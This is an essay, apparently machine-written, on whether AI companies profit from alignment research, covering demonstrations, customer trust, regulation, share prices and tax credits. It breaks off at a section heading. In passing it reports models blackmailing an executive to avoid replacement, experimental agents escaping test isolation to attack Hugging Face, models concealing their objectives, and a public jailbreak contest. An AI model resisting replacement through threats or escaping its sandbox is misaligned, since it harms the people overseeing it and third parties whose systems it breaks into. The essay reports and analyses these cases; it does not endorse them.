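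Proofs written in Lean, a computer language for checking proofs, can be verified without a human referee. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding "exotic" spheres, four-dimensional spaces that match the ordinary sphere under continuous changes of shape but not under smooth ones. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that OpenAI released six papers and a Lean proof that at least one such sphere exists. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, and anyone can run the check.

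Anthropic's demonstration of November 2026 was closer to something customers buy. Its unreleased Claude models found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards and that Anthropic sees no real-world risk to today's security. A bank can learn from this that Claude is good at finding weaknesses in security systems, but it learns less about whether Claude can safely run part of the bank.

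These demonstrations can be very cheap once the model exists. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined 372 mathematical results that OpenAI published in October after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. They very roughly estimated the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Even if all 4,000 attempts had cost $1,000 each, the total would be $4 million, less than IBM spent on Deep Blue. But rivals can match a cheap demonstration more easily, and each new one is less surprising.

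A company that works on theorems can also fail in private and choose when to announce a success, whereas IBM had to play Kasparov on a fixed date. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. According to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), he finished on a Sunday in November, asked the chief executive about announcing the proof, and announced it that Friday, the day after the company's shares began trading. *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by the following Tuesday the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price. Investors were worried about spending on data centres and a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, so the fall doesn't show that the proof was worthless to Anthropic, just as IBM's $4 rise doesn't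 show what Deep Blue was worth.

Announcing too soon can damage a company's reputation. The website Live in the Future recounts how an OpenAI executive presented solutions to Erdős's problems as discoveries, until the mathematician Thomas Bloom showed that the model had found them in published papers. Bloom later signed a paper supporting the May result, and his endorsement carried more weight because he had exposed the earlier mistake. In September OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the news raised questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research, and about whether scientists, who are also potential customers, can safely use AI companies' tools for such work.

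### The mathematicians' complaint

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a protest, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that companies use these problems as a benchmark. Mathematicians, they wrote, value a solution because it has usually required new ideas, which a community then spends years simplifying and teaching to students. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and wrote that companies rush to announce results without isolating the new methods or properly crediting earlier work.

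Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and his work with Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages. The company gets most of its publicity on the first day, but someone will still have to turn those pages into something people can learn from.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the objections would seem weaker over time. He argued that mathematicians have changed their idea of a valid proof before, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. Interpreting a machine's work, he suggested, may take a whole community of mathematicians. He may be right about mathematics, but he doesn't explain why a company would pay them to do it.

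Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao now has mixed feelings about it. A company that relies on eminent scientists to vouch for its demonstrations can lose their support if it seems interested only in the demonstration.

### Which research this motive pays for

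A company that wants publicity favours problems that outsiders have heard of and that it expects to finish soon. Publicity is a good reason to let researchers publish, but it gives the company little reason to let them choose obscure problems. The company also has little reason to keep the team together afterwards, because a second victory over the same opponent would make much less news. Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chess chips, left IBM in 1999. David Ferrucci, who led the Watson team, left the year after the *Jeopardy!* match. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017, after it beat the world's top-ranked player, and moved the researchers to other projects.

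Moving a successful team to a new problem can be sensible, as DeepMind's work on proteins shows. But a company that does this is a poor source of funding for alignment research, which has to continue for as long as companies build more capable models.

### Can alignment research provide a demonstration?

Alignment researchers have no equivalent of beating Kasparov at chess, because success in their field mostly means that something bad does not happen. They also cannot use the proof checker Lean to show that a model is honest, because nobody has stated honesty in precise mathematical terms.

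The nearest equivalent is a public attempt to break a model's safeguards. In February 2025 Anthropic invited people to get past a system that blocked questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 participants tried in more than 300,000 conversations. Four completed all eight levels, one of them using a single method for every level, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes. The contest had a clear result produced by outsiders, but it tested product alignment work and could not show how a far more capable model would behave if it were trying to mislead its developers.

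Long-horizon researchers can more easily demonstrate a failure. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models acted as email assistants at invented companies. When a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, it often threatened to expose the affair. The story spread widely because readers needed no technical knowledge to understand blackmail. Anthropic's own product, Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials of one version of the test.

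Such publicity may still help the company. Businesses rarely volunteer bad news about their products, so when one does, buyers may believe its other statements more readily. They may also prefer a supplier that looks for faults before customers find them. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers and found similar behaviour in many of them, so the results did not make its rivals look safer. A model that can plan blackmail may even seem more capable. Fame can also bring recruits, although the example here is of fame earned in mathematics, not alignment research. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, joined OpenAI's safety team and used the attention to direct people into AI safety.

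The opposite view is that most people will remember only that Claude blackmails executives. A rival that runs no such tests has nothing embarrassing to publish, and many buyers will assume its models are safe. Critics can also dismiss the results as contrived or as a boast about how powerful the models are. Managers who share these worries may delay a paper or ask for a milder one, which would weaken the team's right to publish.

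The first view is more convincing when the company can also test its rivals' models and show that it has since reduced the problem in its own. Without a remedy, the demonstration worries buyers without giving them a reason to choose the company's product. The attention one result attracts doesn't show whether many years of such work would earn customers' trust.

Even if the publicity helps, it doesn't require a large team. At the example team's rates, ten researchers would cost $20 million a year and might produce a few striking cases in that time. The other 90 would cost $180 million. Much of their work would be failed methods, careful measurements and theory that no newspaper would report, so a company that wanted only headlines would have no reason to pay for it.

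## Does safety research win over customers and regulators?

A famous demonstration lets outsiders judge a company once, but businesses and governments must keep deciding whether to trust its products. They cannot tell by inspecting a model how it will behave next month. If safety research reassures them, the company may win contracts or avoid restrictions, and both gains count towards *R* in the decision rule.

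### When research works as a signal

Economists call an action a signal if it reveals something outsiders cannot observe. A signal is informative only if a company without the desired quality would be worse off for copying it.

Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $300 million a year to an AI company, and it costs $50 million a year to run thorough tests and publish the results. A company with well-behaved models gains $250 million by publishing. A company with badly behaved models would also lose $400 million of business when the tests exposed them, so it does better to publish nothing. Buyers can therefore trust the companies that publish, as long as

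*cost of publishing for a safe company < value of being trusted < cost of publishing for an unsafe company*

If the tests were so easy that the unsafe company lost only $100 million of business, it would publish too, and buyers couldn't tell it from the safe one. A large research budget is a poor signal for the same reason, since safe and unsafe companies pay the same prices for researchers and chips.

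Companies have long used scientific papers as signals. Hicks (1995) argued in *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management* that publishing shows other researchers that a company has know-how beyond what it writes down, which builds the reputation it needs to trade knowledge with other organisations. But the audience is mostly other scientists, so much of this benefit belongs in *L*.

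Research can also persuade customers. In *Do Pharmaceutical Sales Respond to Scientific Evidence?*, Azoulay found that both marketing and clinical trials affected which anti-ulcer drugs doctors prescribed. Marketing had the larger effect, but trial results also influenced how hard companies marketed their drugs. Azoulay concluded that drug companies have strong private incentives to pay for clinical research.

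A clinical trial tests the drug a doctor is considering prescribing. The nearest equivalent in AI is testing the model a customer is considering buying, which is product alignment work. Long-horizon research is more like the laboratory science behind some future drug, which gives doctors little reason to prescribe a current one.

### What business customers pay for

Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that safety is a selling point with businesses. A manager at the software company Salesforce told him that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure than its rivals. Kahn attributes some of that security to "constitutional AI", a method that trains a model on a written set of principles. The method began as alignment research and now improves a product, so the resulting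 sales belong in *U*.

However, Kahn also writes that Claude won customers largely because it did better at tasks they cared about, above all programming. The design company Figma chose it for the quality of its code, and Microsoft chose it for its work on spreadsheets and presentations. Anthropic's partnership with Amazon, the largest cloud provider, also helped. Even Anthropic's sales executives tend to define trust as reliability: the model follows instructions and rarely makes things up.

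Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, mentions enterprises drawn by its "safety-focused positioning" and the harm that a lapse would do. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes further warnings to investors, including that Anthropic's models had become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". But shareholders can sue a company for leaving a serious risk out of its prospectus, so companies list almost every risk. Investors can't tell from a warning about customers how many would leave.

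There is little sign that OpenAI lost customers after July 2026, when its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. It should have lost some if businesses put much weight on safety. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an August survey that asked companies for their main platform for building agents. Of the 162 that named one, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. Later that month, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) described corporate spending data that had moved in OpenAI's favour.

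Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered this disappointing and wrote that the company had struggled against OpenAI. He blamed unpopular Claude models, Anthropic's terms for keeping customers' data, and an impressive new OpenAI model.

None of this rules out a smaller or slower effect. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, found that 70% of companies that had replaced the model in a working system needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, so customers who wanted to leave OpenAI might not have managed it by August. The agents had also run on experimental models, so buyers may have thought the attack had little to do with the products they used.

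Many buyers' worries are unrelated to alignment. Forlini's *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (2026) reports that companies increasingly want guaranteed control of their data, and PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) argues that contract terms on data retention can matter more than benchmark scores. Price matters too, with 23% of companies in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) naming the price of processing text as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure, up from 11% a month earlier.

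Customers may even pay for less protection if it interrupts their work. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI warned in September that a new model's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic advertised that its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions. Better research can reduce false alarms without weakening protection against dangerous requests, so it may be worth money even to customers who dislike safeguards.

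Safety research could still pay for itself without making a visible difference in surveys. Anthropic takes in about $67 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. If it kept 40 cents of each extra dollar after the cost of serving customers, the example team would cover its $200 million budget by bringing in another $500 million of sales, an increase of about 0.75%. A survey of 162 companies could not detect an effect that small. A company with $5 billion in sales would need a 10% increase, which should be easier to detect. In both cases, the team covers its budget only if the company would not have made the extra sales without it. If customers mainly want a model that follows instructions, the company could keep most of those sales with product alignment work alone.

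### What the law requires

Regulators can create demand for safety work even if customers don't. By the end of 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed laws covering the largest AI developers:

| Law | Main safety duties | Timing and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
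| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027; up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | EU enforcement powers since August 2026; up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

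To comply with these laws, a company needs people who can test models, investigate incidents and write reports. The laws do not require it to work out how to align systems more capable than its own, let researchers choose their problems, or publish what they find. If compliance took 30 people, which is only a guess, it would cost $60 million a year at the example team's rates for pay and computing. A company could comply by employing testers and still cut its long-horizon researchers.

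The state fines are too small to change this. California's maximum fine for one violation would cover a year's pay for one researcher on the example team, excluding computing costs. Europe's maximum fine would be about $2 billion for a company with $67 billion in revenue, so lowering the chance of such a fine by 10 percentage points would be worth $200 million. But a company would look for the cheapest way to lower that risk, which is probably better testing and security.

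Anthropic's policies suggest that the law may require little. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exchange in which the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its voluntary safety policy. He said the new framework had no binding rules on the company's internal use of models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

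A law could create more demand for long-term research by requiring results that no existing method can deliver. For example, if a regulator refused to approve a model until its developer proved that the model was not hiding its aims, the developer would have to pay for research into how to prove this. The developer might also lobby for an easier standard.

A reputation for safety can antagonise officials as well as reassure them. Kahn reports that the Trump administration was displeased when Anthropic endorsed California's law. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning that it exaggerated dangers to win rules that it could meet more easily than its rivals. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus now lists such hostility as a business risk. In the decision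 rule, the same research might raise *R* in California and lower it in Washington.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have trouble checking a company's safety research because much of it involves unreleased models and confidential data. In October 2026 Anthropic announced it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence is too commercially sensitive, or too useful to criminals, to publish. The evaluators will examine this evidence and publish their conclusions.

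*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the METR evaluators' conclusions. However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays in publication.

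Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss a government examiner.

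One of METR's earlier reviews gives some support to both sides. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the confidential version and calculated from one of its indicators that the factor was 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public got a useful correction it could not have worked out itself, but had to accept METR's conclusion without seeing most of the evidence.

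Outside evaluators could make an in-house alignment team less valuable as a signal. Customers and officials have more reason to believe outsiders than a company's own researchers, and six visiting evaluators cost far less than a team of 100. But evaluators need methods for detecting a model that conceals its aims, and someone has to invent those methods. If Anthropic is right that alignment is becoming harder to measure, existing methods will not be enough for long. The company gains from better methods even if a university or a rival develops them, so the need for evaluation supports long-horizon research in general more than it supports paying for that research in-house.

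### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to be isolated, but they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, gaining access to five customer datasets. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI said the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. Hugging Face concluded that the models had been looking for answers to the test.

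California sued OpenAI in November. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

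The lawsuit is based partly on assurances that OpenAI gave to build its reputation. The state argues that what OpenAI said about monitoring and secure testing misled customers and the public, violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans misleading business practices. The state also makes a separate claim of public nuisance, which it might have brought even if OpenAI had never mentioned safety.

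The possible penalty is hard to estimate because it depends on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, as well as any profits from the alleged practices. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000. If it counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million users who relied on a misleading promise, they would total $5 billion. A company that expected the larger figure would have a strong reason to make its safety claims accurate.

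The company would also have a reason to publish less. Boone reports that the attorney general supported his case with OpenAI's own disclosures, including a research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Alignment researchers need to publish such results, but lawyers may now see them as evidence for the other side. In the earlier example, a false promise should hurt an unsafe company, but if candid research also brings lawsuits, publishing hurts safe companies too. A company could respond by keeping the researchers and restricting what they publish.

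The consequences may also spread to rivals. Bloomberg reported in December that the European Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after each disclosed that its agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, a company could face heavier legal duties for a finished product than for a more dangerous model still in the laboratory, where much alignment research takes place.

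### Is safety research advertising?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it.

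The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led the effort. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories included Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. Nate Soares, who leads a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also signed. People with such different views on AI probably had different reasons for signing, but they all rejected Anthropic's claim to be unusually safe.

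Amodei had answered similar criticism from Calvin in October. He listed decisions that he said had lost Anthropic business, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay in releasing its Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced some of them. By the logic of signalling, they are better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than a research paper would be, because a company that cared only about sales would not have made them voluntarily. But most of them did not require a long-horizon alignment team, so a company could make similar decisions and still close the team.

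The research can also be good even if the critics' charge is true. A drug company may run a trial to help its sales staff, and the trial can still show whether the drug works. But a company that pays for studies because they look reassuring will tend to avoid questions with alarming answers.

Defenders of safety advertising can reply that when a company makes promises, other people can hold it to them. California's lawsuit supports this, and so does the November statement, whose signatories could compare Anthropic's conduct with its earlier pledges. But critics could not stop Anthropic from rewriting those pledges. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

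Public promises would protect an alignment team better if they were about the team. If a company promises that its products will be safe, managers can decide how to keep that promise, and they may decide that testers are enough. If the company instead promised to keep a set number of researchers on long-term problems and give them a set amount of computing, and let an outside evaluator check both each year, it could not quietly move either to product work.

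## Do investors reward companies for doing science?

Shareholders price the whole company every trading day, while customers and officials judge its research only occasionally. If shareholders expect the science to pay off, they should value the company more highly than a similar one that does no science. That extra value is their estimate of all the future gains from the science, less the costs, so adding it to the decision rule would count the same gains and costs twice.

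Investors add to *R* only if they accept a lower return because of the research. Suppose a company raises $10 billion from investors who would normally want 10% a year. They would have to accept 8% for the saving to cover the example team's $200 million budget.

### Estimating the value of science from share prices

Nobody buys shares in a laboratory alone, so economists compare many companies. They check whether those with more science are worth more than others with similar assets, research spending and patents. Simeth and Cincera (2015), in *Corporate Science, Innovation, and Firm Value*, used this equation:

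*log(V/A) = log q + log(1 + b₁·RD/A + b₂·PAT/RD + b₃·PUB/RD) + ε*

where:

- *V* is the firm's market value, meaning the price of all its shares plus its debts.
- *A* is the value of its assets in its accounts. Economists call *V/A* Tobin's Q.
- *q* is the usual valuation of assets in the firm's industry that year.
- *RD* is its stock of research spending, in millions of dollars. Each year's spending adds to the stock, which also loses 15% a year because knowledge goes out of date.
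- *PAT* and *PUB* are its stocks of patents and scientific papers, which shrink at the same rate.
- *b₁*, *b₂* and *b₃* measure how much investors pay for each of these.
- *ε* (epsilon) is everything else that affects the firm's value.

Simeth and Cincera estimated *b₃* at 0.110 for 1,739 American high-technology firms between 1996 and 2006. The expression in brackets averages about 1.08, so one more paper per $1 million of research spending is associated with a market value about 10% higher (0.110 ÷ 1.08). The average firm had only 0.15 papers per $1 million, so one more would be a huge increase. For a mid-sized firm in the sample, with a research stock of $40 million and a market value of about $180 million, one extra paper is associated with about $450,000 more market value.

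The equation holds research spending constant, so it estimates how investors value a company that gets more papers out of the same budget. It doesn't estimate whether spending another $1 million on science would pay off. It also can't show that publishing more papers raises a company's value, since excellent scientists could raise both.

### A falling premium

In *Killing the Golden Goose*, Arora and colleagues applied a similar method to a longer period. They followed 1,014 listed American companies with at least one patent from 1980 to 2007 and matched them to 312,000 papers by their employees. In a revision later in 2015, they estimated that the average company's papers, weighted by citations, fell by about a quarter over the period, and by nearly three quarters among companies that had ever published. Patents and the share of sales spent on R&D held steady. The journal version, *The decline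 of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018), covers 1980 to 2006 and reaches the same conclusions.

They also estimated how much investors paid for papers and patents, and used the prices of 26,884 takeovers to check whether managers valued them the same way when buying other companies.

| Change in value that goes with 1% more of each | Up to 1997 | 1998–2007 |
|---|---|---|
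| Papers, in share prices | +0.066% | +0.024% |
| Patents, in share prices | +0.095% | +0.153% |
| Papers, in takeover prices | +0.169% | −0.043% |
| Patents, in takeover prices | +0.069% | +0.072% |

At the average company, worth $5.9 billion, 10% more papers was associated with about $37 million of extra market value in the earlier period and $14 million in the later one. In the later period, the figures for papers in both the share-price and takeover data are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share-price data start in 1980 and the takeover data in 1985.

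The takeover figures for papers depend on a small group, since only 836 of the acquired companies had published anything. But their scientists' output after the takeovers fits the same pattern. Scientists at companies acquired between 1985 and 1996 published about as much in the three years after the takeover as in the three years before, while at companies acquired between 1997 and 2004, output fell by about a third.

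### Import competition and narrower companies

Science was no less useful to inventors than before. The companies' patents kept citing papers at the same rate, and the cited papers were no older. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for an explanation in the companies' markets.

China's share of imports in the average industry rose from 2% in 1998 to 5% in 2008. In the industries where it rose most, companies published fewer papers and spent less on R&D, equipment and buildings, but took out more patents. The premium on papers fell in the industries most exposed to Chinese competition and held steady in the least exposed. Arora and colleagues suggest that low-cost competition pushes companies away from long-term research and towards work they can patent. They present this as an association, and the premium had begun to fall before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

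This finding counts against the simplest version of the spare-profits answer. Investors paid less for science even at companies that could still afford it, which suggests that the research itself had become less profitable to its owners, not merely that competition had left companies short of cash. Arora and colleagues mention another possibility, that falling profits make investors as well as managers more impatient.

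Their other explanation is that some companies narrowed their range of business. Comparing the tenth of companies that narrowed least with the tenth that narrowed most, they report a drop in publications, which the paper's introduction gives as 87% of average publications. A later passage gives it as 87% of the average decline, which would be a much smaller effect. The premium on papers also fell only at companies that had narrowed, as Nelson's argument about broad companies would predict. However, the average company's sales became only about 6.5% more concentrated over the whole period, so narrowing may explain deep cuts at particular companies but can't explain much of the general decline.

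### Less science, or just fewer papers?

Companies choose which of their results to publish. If they had become more secretive, they could have published fewer papers while doing as much science as before.

Arora and colleagues reply that a secretive company would first hold back applied papers, which are closest to its products. Instead, companies published fewer papers in basic research journals but not in applied ones. The premium followed the same pattern. This is good evidence, although they could classify the journals for only about 40% of the papers.

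They also use evidence from takeovers. A company that buys a laboratory gets its unpublished knowledge too, so secrecy alone shouldn't make buyers pay less for science. This argument is less convincing, because they still measured the acquired company's science by its papers. If the companies with the best science had stopped publishing, papers would have become a poor guide to what the buyer was getting, and the estimated premium for science would have fallen even if buyers wanted it as much as ever.

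### Where investors still paid for papers

Simeth and Cincera's positive result seems to contradict the decline, as does their finding that the share of firms publishing in a given year rose from 37% in 1996 to 53% in 2006. In *Killing the Golden Goose*, the share fell from 30% in 1980 to about 10% in 2007. Simeth and Cincera studied only high-technology industries and used a different database of papers, which may account for some of the difference.

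The two estimates of the premium are easier to reconcile. Simeth and Cincera estimated an average for their whole period, so the premium could have been positive on average even as it fell. Arora and colleagues read an earlier version of Simeth and Cincera's study as implying a decline.

The premium also varied between industries. It was clearest among makers of scientific and medical instruments, whose customers are often scientists or doctors. Drug and biotechnology companies earned a premium only for papers in leading journals. When Simeth and Cincera compared each firm with itself over time, the general premium on papers remained, but the extra premium for leading journals became too small to distinguish from zero. The extra premium may therefore reflect the kind of company that publishes in those journals.

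In information and communication technology, Simeth and Cincera found that investors paid more for companies whose patents cited science, but found no premium for publishing papers. They think rivals in these industries learn too much from what a company publishes. This is the group most like today's AI companies, but the resemblance is limited because it consisted of telephone companies and makers of computers, chips and telecommunications equipment, and left out software firms.

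More recent work also suggests that the value comes from using the science. According to *Standing on the Shoulders of Science*, patents that build directly on scientific papers are worth 26% more on average than unconnected patents in the same technology. Companies that consistently use science have more valuable patents, especially when they build on their own papers. This is encouraging for product alignment work, but it suggests that investors would pay little for long-horizon alignment research.

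### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 gave investors their first chance to trade shares in a company known for alignment research. The company sold about 980 million shares and raised roughly $81 billion, the largest share offering on record, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

Investors could weigh the prospectus's safety claims against the MisAnthropic Statement, but they would have found it hard to value the alignment research. American accounting rules require a listed company to report its total R&D spending, but not how much of it goes to alignment.

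| | Price per share |
|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 |
| Opening trade, 19 November | $111.50 |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 |
| Close, 24 November | $81.91 |
| Close, 4 December | $91.88 |

Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, even though the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). A gain of that size is ordinary, so it is weak evidence of investors' confidence in the company. Banks usually set the offer price below what investors would pay, and by the economist Jay Ritter's count, newly listed American shares have gained nearly a fifth on their first day on average since 1980.

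The fall that followed also had little to do with safety. On 24 November the shares dropped as low as $75.61 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, were down 8% that morning (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*), so most of Anthropic's 9% loss matched a general fall in AI shares. By 4 December the price had risen nearly 11% in one day and was back above the offer price (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*).

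An alignment team is also too small to show up in these movements. Nolan puts Anthropic's value at the end of its first day at about $1.76 trillion, which implies some 18 billion shares. If investors believed that a team like the example one would waste $200 million a year forever, and they required a normal return of 10%, the company's value would fall by $2 billion, or 11 cents a share. The shares rose by about $9 on 4 December alone, and the investment bank Canaccord's price target of $135 was more than $50 above their price on 24 November.

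Better statistics would not help much. At the price on 4 December, $2 billion was about 0.12% of the company's value. If the shares typically move 2.5% a day for unrelated reasons, economists would need about 1,700 similar announcements to detect an effect of that size. They also can't repeat Arora and colleagues' comparison across a thousand companies, because very few listed companies do much alignment research, even counting OpenAI, which plans to list in 2027.

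The research could still have paid for itself at the offering. If a reputation for safety raised the offer price by 1%, it brought Anthropic about $800 million more, enough to fund the example team for four years. But a company collects this money only when it sells new shares.

### Can the directors ignore shareholders?

Shareholders who think alignment research is a waste of money can sell their shares or try to replace the directors. Anthropic designed its voting structure to make the directors harder to replace. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some directors, and it was due to choose a majority of the board within four years. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company may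 also have revised these terms before it went public.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors a further defence. Courts rarely overrule research budgets even at ordinary companies, so the defence probably matters most if someone offers to buy the company. Shareholders need only $2 million of shares to sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose, and many Anthropic employees own far more than that. But such a suit would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

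These arrangements allow the directors to fund alignment research but don't oblige them to. Even if the trust appoints directors who care about it, they could decide that the money would do more good elsewhere. Freedom from the stock market may not protect much research either. Arora and colleagues found that in Europe, papers declined about as fast at private companies as at listed ones.

Directors can ignore investors only while the company doesn't need more of their money. If a company without excess profits has to sell new shares, it must offer buyers a normal return, whatever its voting rules. Spending $2 billion on research that buyers expected to earn nothing would cut the value of a $5 billion company's shares by 40%, though buyers would hardly notice it at a company of Anthropic's size.

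## How much of the cost do tax rules cover?

A company that owes its investors a normal return can still afford research that earns less than it costs if somebody else pays the difference. Governments pay for some research through grants and contracts, and they also give tax relief to any company whose research meets certain rules. In the decision rule, this relief is part of *S*, the subsidy.

American law provides both a credit and a deduction. A $1 million credit cuts a company's tax bill by $1 million, while a $1 million deduction cuts its taxable profit by that amount, which saves $210,000 at the 21% corporate tax rate.

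### The research credit

Congress introduced the research credit in 1981 as a temporary measure and made it permanent in 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) cites an estimate that it will cost the government $188.9 billion between 2025 and 2029. Companies can choose between a regular credit, which usually depends on their past sales, and a more popular simplified one:

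*credit = 14% × (Q − A/2)*

where *Q* is the company's qualifying research spending this year and *A* is its average over the previous three years.

Congress subtracted a base to reward research that companies would not have done anyway. But a company that spends more this year raises its base for the next three years. An extra dollar of research therefore earns 14 cents in credits now and reduces later credits by about 6 cents, leaving about 8 cents.

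A separate credit covers basic research, but only if the company pays a university or a non-profit scientific organisation to do it, rather than using its own staff. The rate is 20% of payments above a base, and for a company as young as OpenAI or Anthropic the base is at least half of the payments. If such a company paid a university $10 million, the credit would be worth at most $1 million. *Federal Research Tax Credit* (Guenther, 2022) notes that companies use this credit much less than the main one.

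### Which costs qualify

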